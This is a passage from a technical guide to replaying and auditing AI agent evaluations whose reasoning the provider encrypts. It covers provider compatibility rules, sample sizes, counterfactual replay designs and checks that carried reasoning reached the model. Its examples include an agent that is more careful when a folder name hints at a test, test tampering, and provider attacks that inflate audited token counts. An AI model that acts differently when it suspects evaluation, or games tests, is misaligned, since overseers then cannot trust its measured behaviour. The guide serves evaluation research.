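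The auditor can also check the number of input tokens, because Anthropic bills only for the blocks that the model sees. The log record for step 3 shows 1,460 input tokens. The auditor can send that logged request again with the same settings and compare the new total with the logged one, including any tokens that the API read from or wrote to its cache. A clearly lower total suggests that the API dropped the earlier blocks. The auditor can then discard the new response.

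The simplest solution is for the auditor to write the requests and the evaluator to send them from the original account. The auditor then has to trust the evaluator to send them unchanged and to return the real responses, unless someone watches or the two agree on a recording method. Another option is to use Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, whose blocks other accounts can read, but the parties have to choose the model before the evaluation.

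Anthropic says account binding protects private information in shared transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. An evaluation organisation that loses its account, perhaps because its tests of dangerous capabilities resembled misuse, presumably can't resume its logged Sonnet 5.5 runs from a new, unlinked account either.

### Which models can read the blocks

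A model always reads its own reasoning blocks, but it can read only some of those from other models. This rule, model binding, applies when someone resumes a run with a newer model or when a service changes the model partway through. These were the rules for five groups of models on Anthropic's own API in November 2026, according to Anthropic:

| Model that continues the run | Other models' blocks it reads | Blocks it can't read |
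|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Each other's, and those of other models including Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | None named |
| Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Each other's, Opus 5.5's and those of earlier models except Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | All Fable and Mythos models |
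| Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models |

A model can generally read reasoning blocks from a less capable model, but not from a more capable one. Anthropic describes this kind of restriction as another measure against distillation, since less capable models may have weaker safeguards. When a model can't read a block, the API drops it regardless of `prefix_mismatch_behavior`. With the beta header, the response lists the reason as `model_binding_mismatch`.

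A harness shouldn't remove reasoning blocks before switching models. The API drops any blocks that the new model can't read, doesn't charge for them, and passes on the ones it can read.

Some runs switch models automatically. Anthropic's API has an optional fallback feature that sends a request to another model after the first one refuses. As of September, requests to Fable 5.1 could fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic says the fallback model doesn't receive Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, so it has to continue from the visible messages and tool calls alone.

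Fallback to another model especially affects resumed runs in tests of cyber or biological capabilities, where refusals are common. In a 40-step run, Fable 5.1 might handle steps 1 to 20 and Opus 5 step 21. If the evaluator resumes from step 22 with Fable 5.1, it can read both models' reasoning blocks, but Opus 5 would get only the reasoning from step 21. Evaluators who want to test a single model should leave fallback off.

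As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps earlier reasoning when a customer resumes a run on another model in the same family. If the new model is from a different family, OpenAI removes that reasoning and the model receives only the visible history. In Green's tests in May, OpenAI accepted reasoning blocks across different models, so a resumption that worked then may not give the model the same context now.

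### Switching platforms

According to Anthropic, as of November, Claude signatures from its own API, Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud work on all three platforms, except for the four models with account binding. For Bedrock, Anthropic names only the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint. AWS also offers Fable 5.1 through `bedrock-runtime`, so it makes sense to test a single block from a log made there before planning a larger replay.

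Whether one model can read another's blocks can also depend on the platform. Opus 5.5 can read Sonnet 5.5's blocks on Anthropic's API and on Google-managed Google Cloud, but Anthropic doesn't list Bedrock as a platform where this works. An evaluator who moves a run to a new platform should keep the same model if possible.

Compatibility can also fail by accident. On 23 January 2026, customers who mixed requests between Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI began getting invalid signature errors. Each platform worked on its own, so Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix them while engineers prepared a fix. Anthropic identified the problem at 05:09 UTC and announced at 07:47 that it had fixed it for new requests.

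The fix didn't repair every existing block. Anthropic warned that responses from 00:00 to 08:00 UTC that day might still fail if a customer later sent them to a different platform. An auditor who gets an invalid signature error from such a log shouldn't assume someone tampered with it. The auditor can recognise these cases from the time and platform in each log record, and sending the block to its original platform may still work.

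In February, users of LiteLLM had a similar problem with OpenAI. Their requests failed because the encrypted reasoning came from a different organisation than the one sending it back. A service that forwards requests can cause this by sending, for example, step 2 of a run through one organisation and step 3 through another, even though the evaluator sees a single connection.

The February failures are hard to reconcile with Green's results from May, when OpenAI accepted blocks from one account on another. OpenAI couldn't reproduce those results, though in one of Green's tests a number from the transferred reasoning appeared in the new session's answer. OpenAI may have applied the organisation check only on some routes or models, or changed it between February and May, but there's no evidence for either explanation.

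Under its rule from November, OpenAI now removes reasoning that came from another organisation, though this doesn't establish what happened in May. An evaluator should therefore send every step of a run through the same organisation. If a forwarding service sits in between, the log should record which account the service used for each request.

### Expiry and retired models

Anthropic's guide to thinking describes signatures in detail but gives no expiry date for them. They could still stop working, because Anthropic controls the keys and having a log doesn't entitle an evaluator to have a future version of the API accept its contents. OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to responses that OpenAI stores, so it doesn't establish how long a customer can use ciphertext from a log.

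Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for its newest Fable and Mythos models. This requirement applies to data that Anthropic holds, and Anthropic doesn't describe it as a limit on the signatures that customers hold.

Evaluators who expect to resume runs much later can keep a short, finished conversation from each model and resend it to the API once a month. If the same request starts to fail, or its input token count drops, they will know they have lost access to the reasoning before they need the important logs. They won't be able to recover it, but they can avoid promising a replay that no longer works.

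Model retirement is a more immediate limit. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and every request to that model on Anthropic's API now returns an error. An Opus 4.1 run can't be continued there on the original model, even if the signatures in its log are intact. On 30 September, Anthropic announced that Sonnet 4.5 would leave its API on 30 November, which gave evaluators two months to finish any work that needed it.

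A model retired from one platform may still be available on another. Anthropic no longer offers Sonnet 4 on its own API, but says the model was still available through Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Google Cloud as of November. Signatures generally work across these platforms, so an old Sonnet 4 run might resume there, though only a test would confirm it. Researchers can also request continued access to Opus 4.1 through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program.

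A newer model may still read the old blocks. Opus 5.5, for example, reads reasoning from earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and Anthropic's rules don't exclude retired ones. An evaluator could therefore give Opus 5.5 the first three steps of a Sonnet 4.5 run and let it continue. This would test how Opus 5.5 behaves with another model's reasoning, but it can't show what Sonnet 4.5 would have done at step 4.

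The newest models may leave the least accessible logs. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning blocks that either model produces, and only in the original account or a linked one. Once Anthropic retires both models, no model will be able to read those blocks unless Anthropic allows a later one to.

### What happens when the conditions change

The table covers encrypted reasoning that the customer holds. Unless a cell gives another date, the rules are from November and December 2026 for Anthropic, November 2026 for OpenAI and August 2026 for Google. "Unclear" means no stated provider rule or published test settles the result.

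| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same account and model, unchanged history | Works while the model is available | Works if the harness returns every item in order | Works if every required signature is in place; otherwise a 400 error |
| Other account | Silent drop for Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless the accounts are linked; works for other models | Drop if the organisation differs; error through LiteLLM in February; worked in Green's tests in May | Unclear |
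| Other model | Works if the new model can read the blocks; otherwise a drop, which the response reports only with the beta header | Works within the same family; drop between families | Unclear between Gemini models; another company's tool calls need Google's bypass string |
| Changed prefix | Error by default where Anthropic enforces the check, or a reported drop with `drop_block`; works on exempt accounts | Newer models may drop the reasoning silently | Unclear |
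| Other platform | Works between Anthropic's API, Bedrock's `bedrock-mantle` and Google-managed Google Cloud; silent drop for account-bound blocks if the accounts aren't linked | Unclear | Unclear |

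## Re-running an evaluation and changing one step

A re-run doesn't send back any old reasoning, so the rules about accounts and changed histories don't affect it. It needs only the original model, plus the task, settings and starting files from the old log, but its result is a new sample of the model's behaviour.

### Why the same request leads to a different run

A language model picks each token at random from a set of weighted options. In the date-parser run, the model may write hundreds of reasoning tokens before its first tool call, and a different choice at any of them can change what it does next. In one re-run, it might read a note that the test is out of date and leave the parser unchanged. The evaluator can see that the tool calls differ, but not where the reasoning first diverged, because both versions arrive as ciphertext.

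Lowering the temperature would reduce this variation, but Anthropic's recent models don't allow it. They also reject non-default values of `top_p` and `top_k`, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens. As of November 2026, these restrictions apply to Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and all Fable and Mythos models. Setting `top_p` to 1, which would turn off its filtering, also fails because the default is 0.99.

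On an older model such as Opus 4.6, a harness can still lower the temperature if it uses an earlier API version and turns thinking off. This makes the results vary less, but they measure the model without its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the client libraries released on 21 October use the new API version by default, so a routine library update can break a harness that sets a temperature.

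Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs. Providers usually process requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

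Providers also change their systems between runs. On 3 November, for example, Anthropic listed Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 as models whose text carries its watermark. Text watermarks often work by slightly changing which words a model chooses. There is no evidence that this one affects scores, but an evaluator comparing two versions of a task should alternate runs of the two rather than run one in October and the other in November.

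### How many runs a comparison needs

Because each run is a sample, two sets of runs will differ even if nothing has changed. For two arms of *n* runs each, where the model succeeds at a rate of about *p* in both, the standard error of the difference is:

```text
standard error = √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)
```

With 50 runs per arm and success near 50%, this gives 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, or about 20 points. If the model succeeds in 24 of 50 runs with the original task and 30 of 50 with the altered one, the measured gain is 12 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 32.

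To plan a comparison, the evaluator first chooses the smallest difference *d* worth detecting. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the true difference is *d*, the comparison will find a statistically significant result four times out of five:

```text
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²
```

For a difference of 10 points near 50%, this comes to about 390 runs per arm. These are the figures for other sizes:

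| Runs per arm | 95% interval for the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±20 points | 28 points |
| 100 | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | ±10 points | 14 points |
| 390 | ±7 points | 10 points |
| 1,570 | ±3.5 points | 5 points |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many runs. Studying rare behaviour also takes many runs, about 370 per arm to detect an increase from 2% to 6% in how often a model tampers with a test. If none of 50 runs shows tampering, the true rate could still be around 6%.

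These figures apply only to repeated runs of one task, and more repeats wouldn't show how the model would do on other tasks. With a benchmark of many tasks, it helps to run each task in both arms and compare the results task by task, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out.

### Replaying from the middle

Fully re-running two arms of 390 runs, with 40 steps per run, would take 31,200 model calls. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how agents manage their context, gives another objection to full re-runs, which is that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Its method keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits what the model sees at that decision, and compares samples from the two versions. If only the next action matters, this takes one call per sample, or 780 for the same two arms. Sampling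 only the next action would miss an effect that first appears several steps later.

Reading the finished log takes even less work, but it can't establish a cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label assigned from a completed transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. It cites HORIZON, a study in which a model assigned causes to more than 3,100 runs without resuming any of them. It also found few studies that restore a run to an intermediate state and let the same agent continue.

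In the date-parser run, a reader might think the failure message from step 1 caused the edit, because the message required the month first. The only way to find out is to change the message and see whether the edit still happens.

*CausalFlow* (2026) asks a model for several corrected versions of a step, then re-executes everything after it. The step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one correction leads to success. Under this rule, too many steps count as responsible when the agent's results vary between runs. If 30% of continuations from the unchanged step would succeed, five corrections that make no difference still have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator using this method should also continue from the unchanged step as many times as from the corrected versions.

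*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It also resamples the step from the same model, so the replacement is something the model could have done itself. This suits hidden reasoning well, because the API generates new reasoning along with the new action. However, the method's validation used synthetic cases with known causes, so its performance on real failures is less certain.

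*ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores a diagnosis by replaying the run with the proposed fix, notes that a fix can work without addressing the earliest cause. For example, making the agent ask the user at step 3 might prevent the bad edit even if the real fault was the test it read about at step 1.

### Which changes keep the reasoning

Under Anthropic's prefix check (September 2026), editing a message invalidates only the reasoning blocks after it, so the position of the edit determines which of these experiments an evaluator can run without losing reasoning. In a series of tool calls, tool result *k* comes between reasoning blocks *k* and *k* + 1. The evaluator can therefore cut the run after the model's tool call at step *k*, supply a different result and let the model continue. Blocks 1 to *k* stay valid because they precede the change, and the cut has removed all later blocks from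 the history.

The harness can't change an early message and keep the reasoning that came later. Take a run that has reached step 40, with one reasoning block per step, and an evaluator who wants to edit its history before requesting step 41:

| Edited part | Valid blocks | Invalid blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result 40 | 1 to 40 | None |
| Tool result 12 | 1 to 12 | 13 to 40, or 28 of 40 |
| Tool result 1 | 1 | 2 to 40, or 39 of 40 |
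| System prompt or first user message | None | 1 to 40 |

These counts come from Anthropic's documented rule, not from a test. They apply where Anthropic enforces the check. On an exempt account, the model would still receive all 40 blocks, but blocks 13 to 40 might repeat the original version of result 12 and so partly undo the edit.

Editing a tool result leads to the same counts with OpenAI's newest models. According to OpenAI, as of November 2026, GPT-6.2 and later models remove any reasoning item that follows inserted or edited content. The response lists the removal in `input_transformations` with the reason `prefix_mismatch`. A replay can also lose reasoning if the harness changes `safety_identifier`, an optional label for the end user, or includes it in only the original request or only the new one.

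OpenAI's rule on deletions is looser than Anthropic's. Deleting a whole item without editing the others doesn't by itself count as changing the prefix. On GPT-6.2, an evaluator might therefore remove an early message and keep the reasoning that followed it, though that reasoning may still discuss the deleted message.

OpenAI's stored mode makes it easy to repeat a change made late in a run. An evaluator can branch many requests from the same stored response by passing its ID, half with the original tool result and half with the edited one. OpenAI charges for the earlier input again on every branch.

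Whether an evaluator can replace the model's own tool call is less clear. The call at step 12 comes after block 12, so the prefix rule alone seems to allow a different call with the old reasoning still in place. But Anthropic tells customers to return assistant messages unchanged, and the edited history would contain reasoning for one action followed by a different action. The model might treat this as a mistake and correct it, which isn't what the evaluator wanted to test. Resampling the whole step is cleaner, because the harness sends the history up to tool result 11 and the model generates a new block 12 with an action that fits it.

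All continuations from one cut share the same first steps, so a strong effect across 390 continuations might still depend on something unusual in that log. If the claim is about the task in general, it would be better to continue, say, 39 logged runs ten times each in each arm, and treat the logged run as the unit when calculating the interval.

### The control for missing reasoning

Sometimes an evaluator needs to edit an early message and keep the later actions as they were. For example, an agent might be tidying a company's database. Tool result 12 is a folder listing that includes the name `eval_sandbox`. At step 41, the agent asks for confirmation before deleting old customer records. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent would be as careful without the hint that the task is a test.

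Renaming the folder in tool result 12 and requesting step 41 many times does not isolate the effect of the hint if the API drops the invalid blocks. The edited version then lacks both the hint and the reasoning from steps 13 to 40, and an agent that has lost its plan may well act differently whatever the folder is called.

A third arm separates the two differences. It keeps the original folder name and removes the same 28 blocks. The results might look like this, with invented figures and 390 samples per arm:

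| Arm | Folder name in result 12 | Blocks 13 to 40 | Agent asks before deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `eval_sandbox` | Kept | 70% |
| Control | `eval_sandbox` | Removed | 55% |
| Edited | `archive` | Removed | 50% |

Without the control, the evaluator would see a 20-point fall and might report that the agent is careful mainly when it suspects a test. But 15 of those points also appear in the control, where the hint is still there. The remaining 5 points have an interval from about −2 to 12, so they could be due to chance.

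For Anthropic's models, it is probably best for the harness to delete every `thinking` and `redacted_thinking` block from steps 13 to 40 in both the control and edited arms, leaving the text and tool calls in place. Anthropic documents this kind of removal for whole histories and for turns a harness carries past a summary, so the evaluator should test it with one request before relying on it here.

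Relying on `drop_block` to remove the invalid reasoning blocks may cause a further problem if the experiment continues past step 41. Under Anthropic's September rule, every reasoning block after the first failing one is lost. Read literally, this includes the new block from step 41 for as long as the invalid blocks stay in the history, so the model would start step 42 without the reasoning it had just produced. If the harness has already deleted the old blocks, it can set the API to return an error on any mismatch, and the new reasoning should survive.

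On GPT-6.2, deleting reasoning items by hand may produce the missing-item error that developers reported for earlier models. A harmless edit to the same tool result, such as an extra space at the end, should make OpenAI remove the same 28 items. The evaluator can confirm this by comparing the `input_transformations` lists from both arms.

### A better test of the hint

The control arm corrects for the missing reasoning, but it can hide the effect the evaluator is looking for. If the agent noticed the folder name, it may have recorded its suspicion only in block 13, which both the control and edited arms lack. A small difference between the arms is therefore weak evidence that the hint had no effect in the original run, and some of the 15-point fall may come from losing that suspicion.

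Cutting the run at step 12 avoids this. The harness sends the history up to the request for the folder listing, with blocks 1 to 12 intact, and returns either the original listing or the edited one. The model then generates everything from step 13 onwards. Both arms keep all their earlier reasoning, and the difference between them includes the effect of anything the agent concluded from the folder name. This experiment answers the question, although each sample needs up to 28 more steps to reach step 40.

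Input is cheaper when the provider caches the history that the runs share. On 7 October, Anthropic cut the price of reading cached input on Sonnet 5.5 to a twentieth of the normal input price.

The harness has to rename the folder in both the listing and the test environment, or the agent will see the hint again the next time it looks at the folder. Some continuations will never reach the point of deleting anything. If the evaluator counts only those that do, the two arms may no longer be comparable, because the folder name could affect which runs reach that point. A measure such as "deletes records without asking" avoids this problem because it can be applied to every run.

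This design can't remove suspicion that the agent already had. If the task description sounded artificial, blocks 1 to 12 may already contain that suspicion in both arms, and the folder name would then add little to it. Nobody outside the provider can check whether they do. When the hint is in the system prompt or the first user message, there is no earlier point to cut at, so the evaluator has to compare full re-runs with and without the hint.

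An evaluator can also add a hint instead of removing one. On Anthropic's newest models, a system message placed after tool result 12 could state that the session is a test, and all 12 earlier blocks would remain valid. With the beta option `clear_at` set to `next_user_message`, the model sees that message for only one step. Later reasoning also stays valid because the harness leaves the message in the history, even though it no longer reaches the model. Comparing this version with one where the message remains visible would show whether a brief hint affects the rest of the run. It wouldn't show what effect the folder name had, because an explicit statement is a much stronger hint.

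### Resampling inside the reasoning

Researchers can do more when they can read and edit the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied two small open-weight models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each sentence of the models' reasoning, the researchers regenerated the reasoning from that point and measured how much the answers changed. One measure, counterfactual importance, used KL divergence, which expresses how much two probability distributions differ. Another, forced-answer importance, was based on the answer the model gave when made to stop reasoning early.

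In both models, sentences that planned or dealt with uncertainty had more counterfactual importance than sentences that calculated or recalled a fact. If the pattern also holds for agents, the decisive sentence in the date-parser run might be something like "I'll treat the test as correct" rather than the line that works out the new date format. This extrapolates from two small models, but an evaluator would want to ask this kind of question about block 3.

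*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling. It includes a method that resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is, because deleting a sentence once doesn't always remove the idea. If an evaluator deletes the line about trusting the test, for example, the model may write it again two sentences later.

These methods require starting the model from a chosen point in its own reasoning. The encrypted APIs don't allow this, because a customer can only return each block whole. Anthropic ignores any text that a customer writes into an omitted block. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject prefill, an older technique in which the customer writes the beginning of a response and the model continues it.

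| Experiment | Open-weight model | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Resample from a chosen sentence | Possible | Impossible |
| Delete or rewrite a sentence | Possible | Impossible |
| Stop at a chosen sentence and force an answer | Possible | Impossible |
| Change an early message and keep later reasoning | Possible | Blocked where the provider enforces the prefix check |
| Resample a whole step | Possible | Possible with the earlier blocks |
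| Change the latest tool result and continue | Possible | Possible with the earlier blocks |

The restriction also affects methods built for agents. *CausalFlow* can correct either a reasoning step or a tool call, but someone who can't read the reasoning can use it only to correct tool calls.

Summaries allow a rough substitute. An evaluator can resample step 3 of the date-parser run 200 times with summaries on, then pick some responses whose summary mentions the comment about day-first dates and some whose summary doesn't. All the chosen responses should make the same edit, so that differences in the edit don't affect the result. Each response contains an authentic reasoning block with an unchanged prefix, so the API should accept it as the starting point for step 4. Continuing from both groups would show whether the agent later reconsiders its edit more often when its reasoning seems to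 have addressed the comment.

Even then, the two groups may differ in other ways that the summaries leave out, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than changing one sentence of the reasoning. To change a sentence, the evaluator would have to run the task on an open-weight model, whose reasoning may differ from that of the model in the original log.

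## What an evaluator can verify about the carried reasoning

Resuming a run from the middle only makes sense if the model gets its earlier reasoning back. A saved request shows that the harness sent the blocks, but a request can succeed even when the API leaves some of them out of the model's input. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence that the model received the reasoning, and separate evidence of what the reasoning said or which model produced it.

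### Whether the block is genuine

An evaluator can test Anthropic's signature check by sending two requests, one with block 3 exactly as logged and one with a single character of its signature changed. If the API accepts the first and rejects the second, the provider almost certainly issued block 3 as logged. The same test should work with OpenAI's encrypted reasoning, since OpenAI's API also rejected Green's altered blocks.

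The evaluator needs the altered copy because acceptance alone doesn't prove that the API checked anything. Gemini, for example, accepts Google's bypass string in place of a real signature.

Outsiders can't verify a block themselves. If it had a conventional digital signature, anyone could verify it with the provider's published key. Green found no such signature in Anthropic's blocks, so an auditor has to submit the block to the API. Once the API stops accepting a block, an auditor can't distinguish it from random characters.

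A genuine block can also be in the wrong place. Where Anthropic enforces the prefix check, an accepted block must follow the same history as when the model produced it, which rules out most blocks from other runs. But the prefix covers only what comes before the block, so if an evaluator sampled step 3 twenty times, all twenty blocks would have the same prefix. The check apparently couldn't detect a log that paired the reasoning from one sample with the edit from another.

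The evaluator can much more easily establish that the harness sent the block back, because they have the saved request. A reader of the published log has to trust the evaluator on this. If a forwarding service sits between the harness and the model API, the request shows only what the harness sent to that service.

### What a successful request means

A successful response can mean three things about a reasoning block:

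- **The API accepted it.** The request went through, but the API may have dropped the block without an error.
- **The API decrypted it into the model's context.** The model could use the reasoning at this step.
- **It influenced the next step.** The model would have acted differently, or at least with different probabilities, if the reasoning had been different.

A status code of 200 establishes only acceptance, as the transplanted blocks in Cryptography Engineering showed.

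### Whether the block reached the model

Both Anthropic and OpenAI can report dropped reasoning in `input_transformations`. As of November 2026, OpenAI gives five possible reasons for the drop. `turn_boundary` means the reasoning came from an earlier turn and the model uses only reasoning from the current turn. `model_mismatch` can apply even when the new model is in the same family, if it is less capable.

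The `reasoning.context` value in OpenAI's response is weaker evidence, because it can say `all_turns` even if the harness lost every earlier reasoning item.

Input token counts provide another check. If a block reached the model, removing it should lower the count by roughly the length of the reasoning. For step 4 of the date-parser run, the evaluator can send the same request with fewer and fewer blocks, starting from the front because Anthropic's prefix check allows that. The table uses invented figures and assumes that blocks 1, 2 and 3 contain 120, 300 and 900 tokens:

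| Blocks in the request | Input tokens if the model sees them | Input tokens if the API drops them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2,490 | 1,170 |
| 2 and 3 | 2,370 | 1,170 |
| 3 | 2,070 | 1,170 |
| None | 1,170 | 1,170 |

The totals must include tokens that the API read from or wrote to its cache. The evaluator should keep the thinking and effort settings the same, because Anthropic puts them in the prompt, but can set a low `max_tokens` to save money, since the responses themselves don't matter. If the API rejects one of the middle versions, the evaluator can still tell from the first and last rows whether any reasoning got through.

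Whether this test works depends on the provider's billing rules:

- **Anthropic.** The test should work, because Anthropic doesn't bill for dropped blocks.
- **OpenAI.** The test needs calibration first, because the rule that reasoning counts as output doesn't settle how OpenAI counts old reasoning in a later request. An evaluator can find out by sending the second turn of a GPT-5.6 conversation once with `current_turn` and once with `all_turns`. If the second count is higher by about the number of reasoning tokens from the first turn, the test works on that model.
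- **Google.** A similar calibration may be possible with the bypass string. The evaluator sends the same history once with the real signatures and once with the string in their place, then compares the input counts. If they are equal, the counts are no help.

Cache reads can support the result. When Anthropic's API drops a block, the prompt stops matching the cache from that point on, so an unexpected fall in cache reads at step 4 may mean that a block was dropped. It may also mean that the cache expired or the effort setting changed. A full cache hit is evidence that the reasoning was kept only if the previous request included it, because a prompt that lacked the reasoning both times would also match. OpenAI's 2025 models cached only prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, so this check doesn't work on shorter test conversations with them.

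All these figures come from the provider. An evaluator can use them to detect the likely problems, a faulty harness or silently dropped reasoning, but not to detect a provider that misreports its own counts.

### Whether it influenced the next step

A guessing game can test this without relying on token counts. The harness gives the model a tool called `ready` and prompts it to think of a common object, keep it secret and call the tool. In the tool result, the player gives up and asks for the word. The harness sends the request containing this result 20 times with the reasoning block and 20 times without it.

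Suppose all 20 answers with the block are "lantern", while the answers without it include a dozen different objects. The word appears nowhere in the visible history, so the model must have got it from the block. The requests without the block are necessary because models give some answers more often than others, and "lantern" might be a common one.

A failed game is harder to interpret because the model may not have chosen a word in its reasoning, or may have skipped reasoning altogether. Some Claude models might also refuse to reveal the word, because Anthropic may treat the request as an attempt to extract reasoning. A successful game is a good check before an evaluation because it shows that the model can use its carried reasoning under this setup, but it doesn't show that block 3 affected step 4 of the date-parser run.

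Continuing the run with and without block 3 isn't enough for that, because simply losing the block could change how the model behaves.

Comparing several genuine blocks avoids this problem. The evaluator resamples step 3 until ten responses make the same edit with the same visible text, each with its own hidden reasoning, and continues the run 40 times from each. If the model rereads the comment about date order in about 30% of all continuations, chance alone would give each group of 40 a standard error of about 7 points:

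```text
√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.07
```

If the rates range from 5% to 70% across the ten groups, they vary far too much for chance to explain. The visible content is the same in every group, so the difference must come from the hidden blocks. If the rates are all close to 30%, the reasoning at step 3 probably has little effect on this behaviour, perhaps because the source code and the edit already give the model enough information.

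This still estimates an effect over many continuations. Nobody can establish from the log that block 3 caused the particular action at step 4, because the model might have taken the same action with different reasoning.

### How long the reasoning was

In OpenAI's sample request for a joke, 128 of the 148 output tokens (86%) were hidden reasoning. The other 20 are the joke and perhaps some formatting. An evaluator can run the joke through a tokenizer to see whether 20 is plausible, but can't check the 128 this way because the reasoning text isn't available.

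*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports another o4-mini response, in which 2,624 of 2,950 output tokens (89%) were reasoning tokens. This reasoning count and the earlier one are both multiples of 64, so OpenAI may have rounded them. Two examples can't establish that, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of a few dozen tokens.

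The length of the ciphertext gives a rough second measure of how much reasoning a block contains. English text takes about four bytes per token, and Base64, the encoding these fields use, turns every three bytes into four characters. A block with 900 tokens of reasoning would therefore be about 4,800 characters long, plus a fixed overhead. This estimate assumes that the provider encrypts the reasoning as uncompressed plain text, but outsiders don't know whether it does. A safer method is to plot ciphertext length against reported reasoning tokens for a few dozen responses and use the measured relationship.

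The relationship between signature length and the amount of reasoning holds only for one model and one format. Anthropic says signatures are significantly longer in Claude 4 and later models than in earlier ones, so a longer signature on a newer model doesn't mean more reasoning. In Green's 80 trials, the model did either a simple computation or a very long one, so the results show that length can distinguish a little reasoning from a lot, but not whether it can distinguish 800 tokens from 900.

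An evaluator who uses Anthropic's API can compare three figures for the same block: the output token count minus the tokens in the visible text, the length of the signature, and the number of input tokens added when the harness sends the block back. If one figure is far too large or small relative to the others, something is wrong with the log or the request. Agreement among them isn't independent confirmation, because all three come from Anthropic.

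### Outside audits of hidden token counts

Researchers have tried to check these counts because customers pay for tokens they can't see. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider converts each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and commits to all the embeddings with a hash tree. A hash tree reduces many items to one short value, so the provider can't change an item later without changing that value. The auditor then asks for a small sample of the embeddings and checks that it belongs to the tree.

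This shows that the provider committed to a certain number of tokens, but those tokens could be filler. CoIn therefore also scores whether sampled tokens fit their surroundings and whether passages of reasoning fit the answer. In tests on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, it detected an average of 94.7% of inflated cases when there were three fake tokens for every real one. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1%.

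PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, needs no hidden data during the audit. A smaller model reads the prompt and answer and predicts how many tokens the reasoning took. In the case they highlight, 63.81% of its predictions were within 33% of the true count. PALACE would probably do worse on agents, because a short tool call gives the smaller model little information for its prediction. For example, the edit at step 3 looks the same whether it followed 100 tokens of reasoning or 2,000.

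Both methods depend on the provider. CoIn needs it to build the hash tree, and PALACE needs training data that the provider releases. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested how far a dishonest provider could exploit this, along with a third method that checks token counts when the customer can read all the reasoning:

| Audit method | Attack | Average or net inflation |
|---|---|---|
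| CoIn | Append copies of the real reasoning | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Plant a trigger phrase in the training data | 247% |
| Statistical test with visible reasoning | Overstate every tenth count by 10,000 tokens and understate the rest by 41 | 50.85% |

The PALACE figure is the average for answers that contain the trigger phrase. The experiments show what a provider could do, but they aren't evidence that any provider does it. They also show that a better detector wouldn't be enough. CoIn can reject exact copies, but copies with a few extra tokens still passed and inflated the count by 687%. When the auditor chose the scoring model only after the provider had committed, the share of fabricated passages that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues argue that this makes cheating harder but doesn't fix the basic weakness, which is that plausible reasoning isn't proof that the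 model generated it.

Evaluators have less reason than customers with large bills to worry about inflated token counts, since a provider has little to gain from overstating the count at step 3. But they shouldn't assume that anyone outside the company has checked a reasoning-token count just because it is exact.

### What the reasoning said, and whether the summary matches

None of the signals above shows whether block 3 mentions the comment. The guessing game recovers one word because the evaluator planned for it. If the evaluator later asks the model what it thought at step 3, the model generates a new answer, which may be wrong or incomplete.

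An evaluator can check a summary against the visible history. If, according to the summary of step 3, the model read a comment in the test file, but the model never opened that file, then either the model's reasoning or the summary is wrong. A correct reference to the source code makes the summary more plausible.

Length also limits what a summary can contain. The summary "The comment says day first, but the test is authoritative" is 10 words long. If the step used 900 reasoning tokens, the summary must leave out almost all the detail, perhaps including the doubt an evaluator is looking for.

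### Which model produced the block

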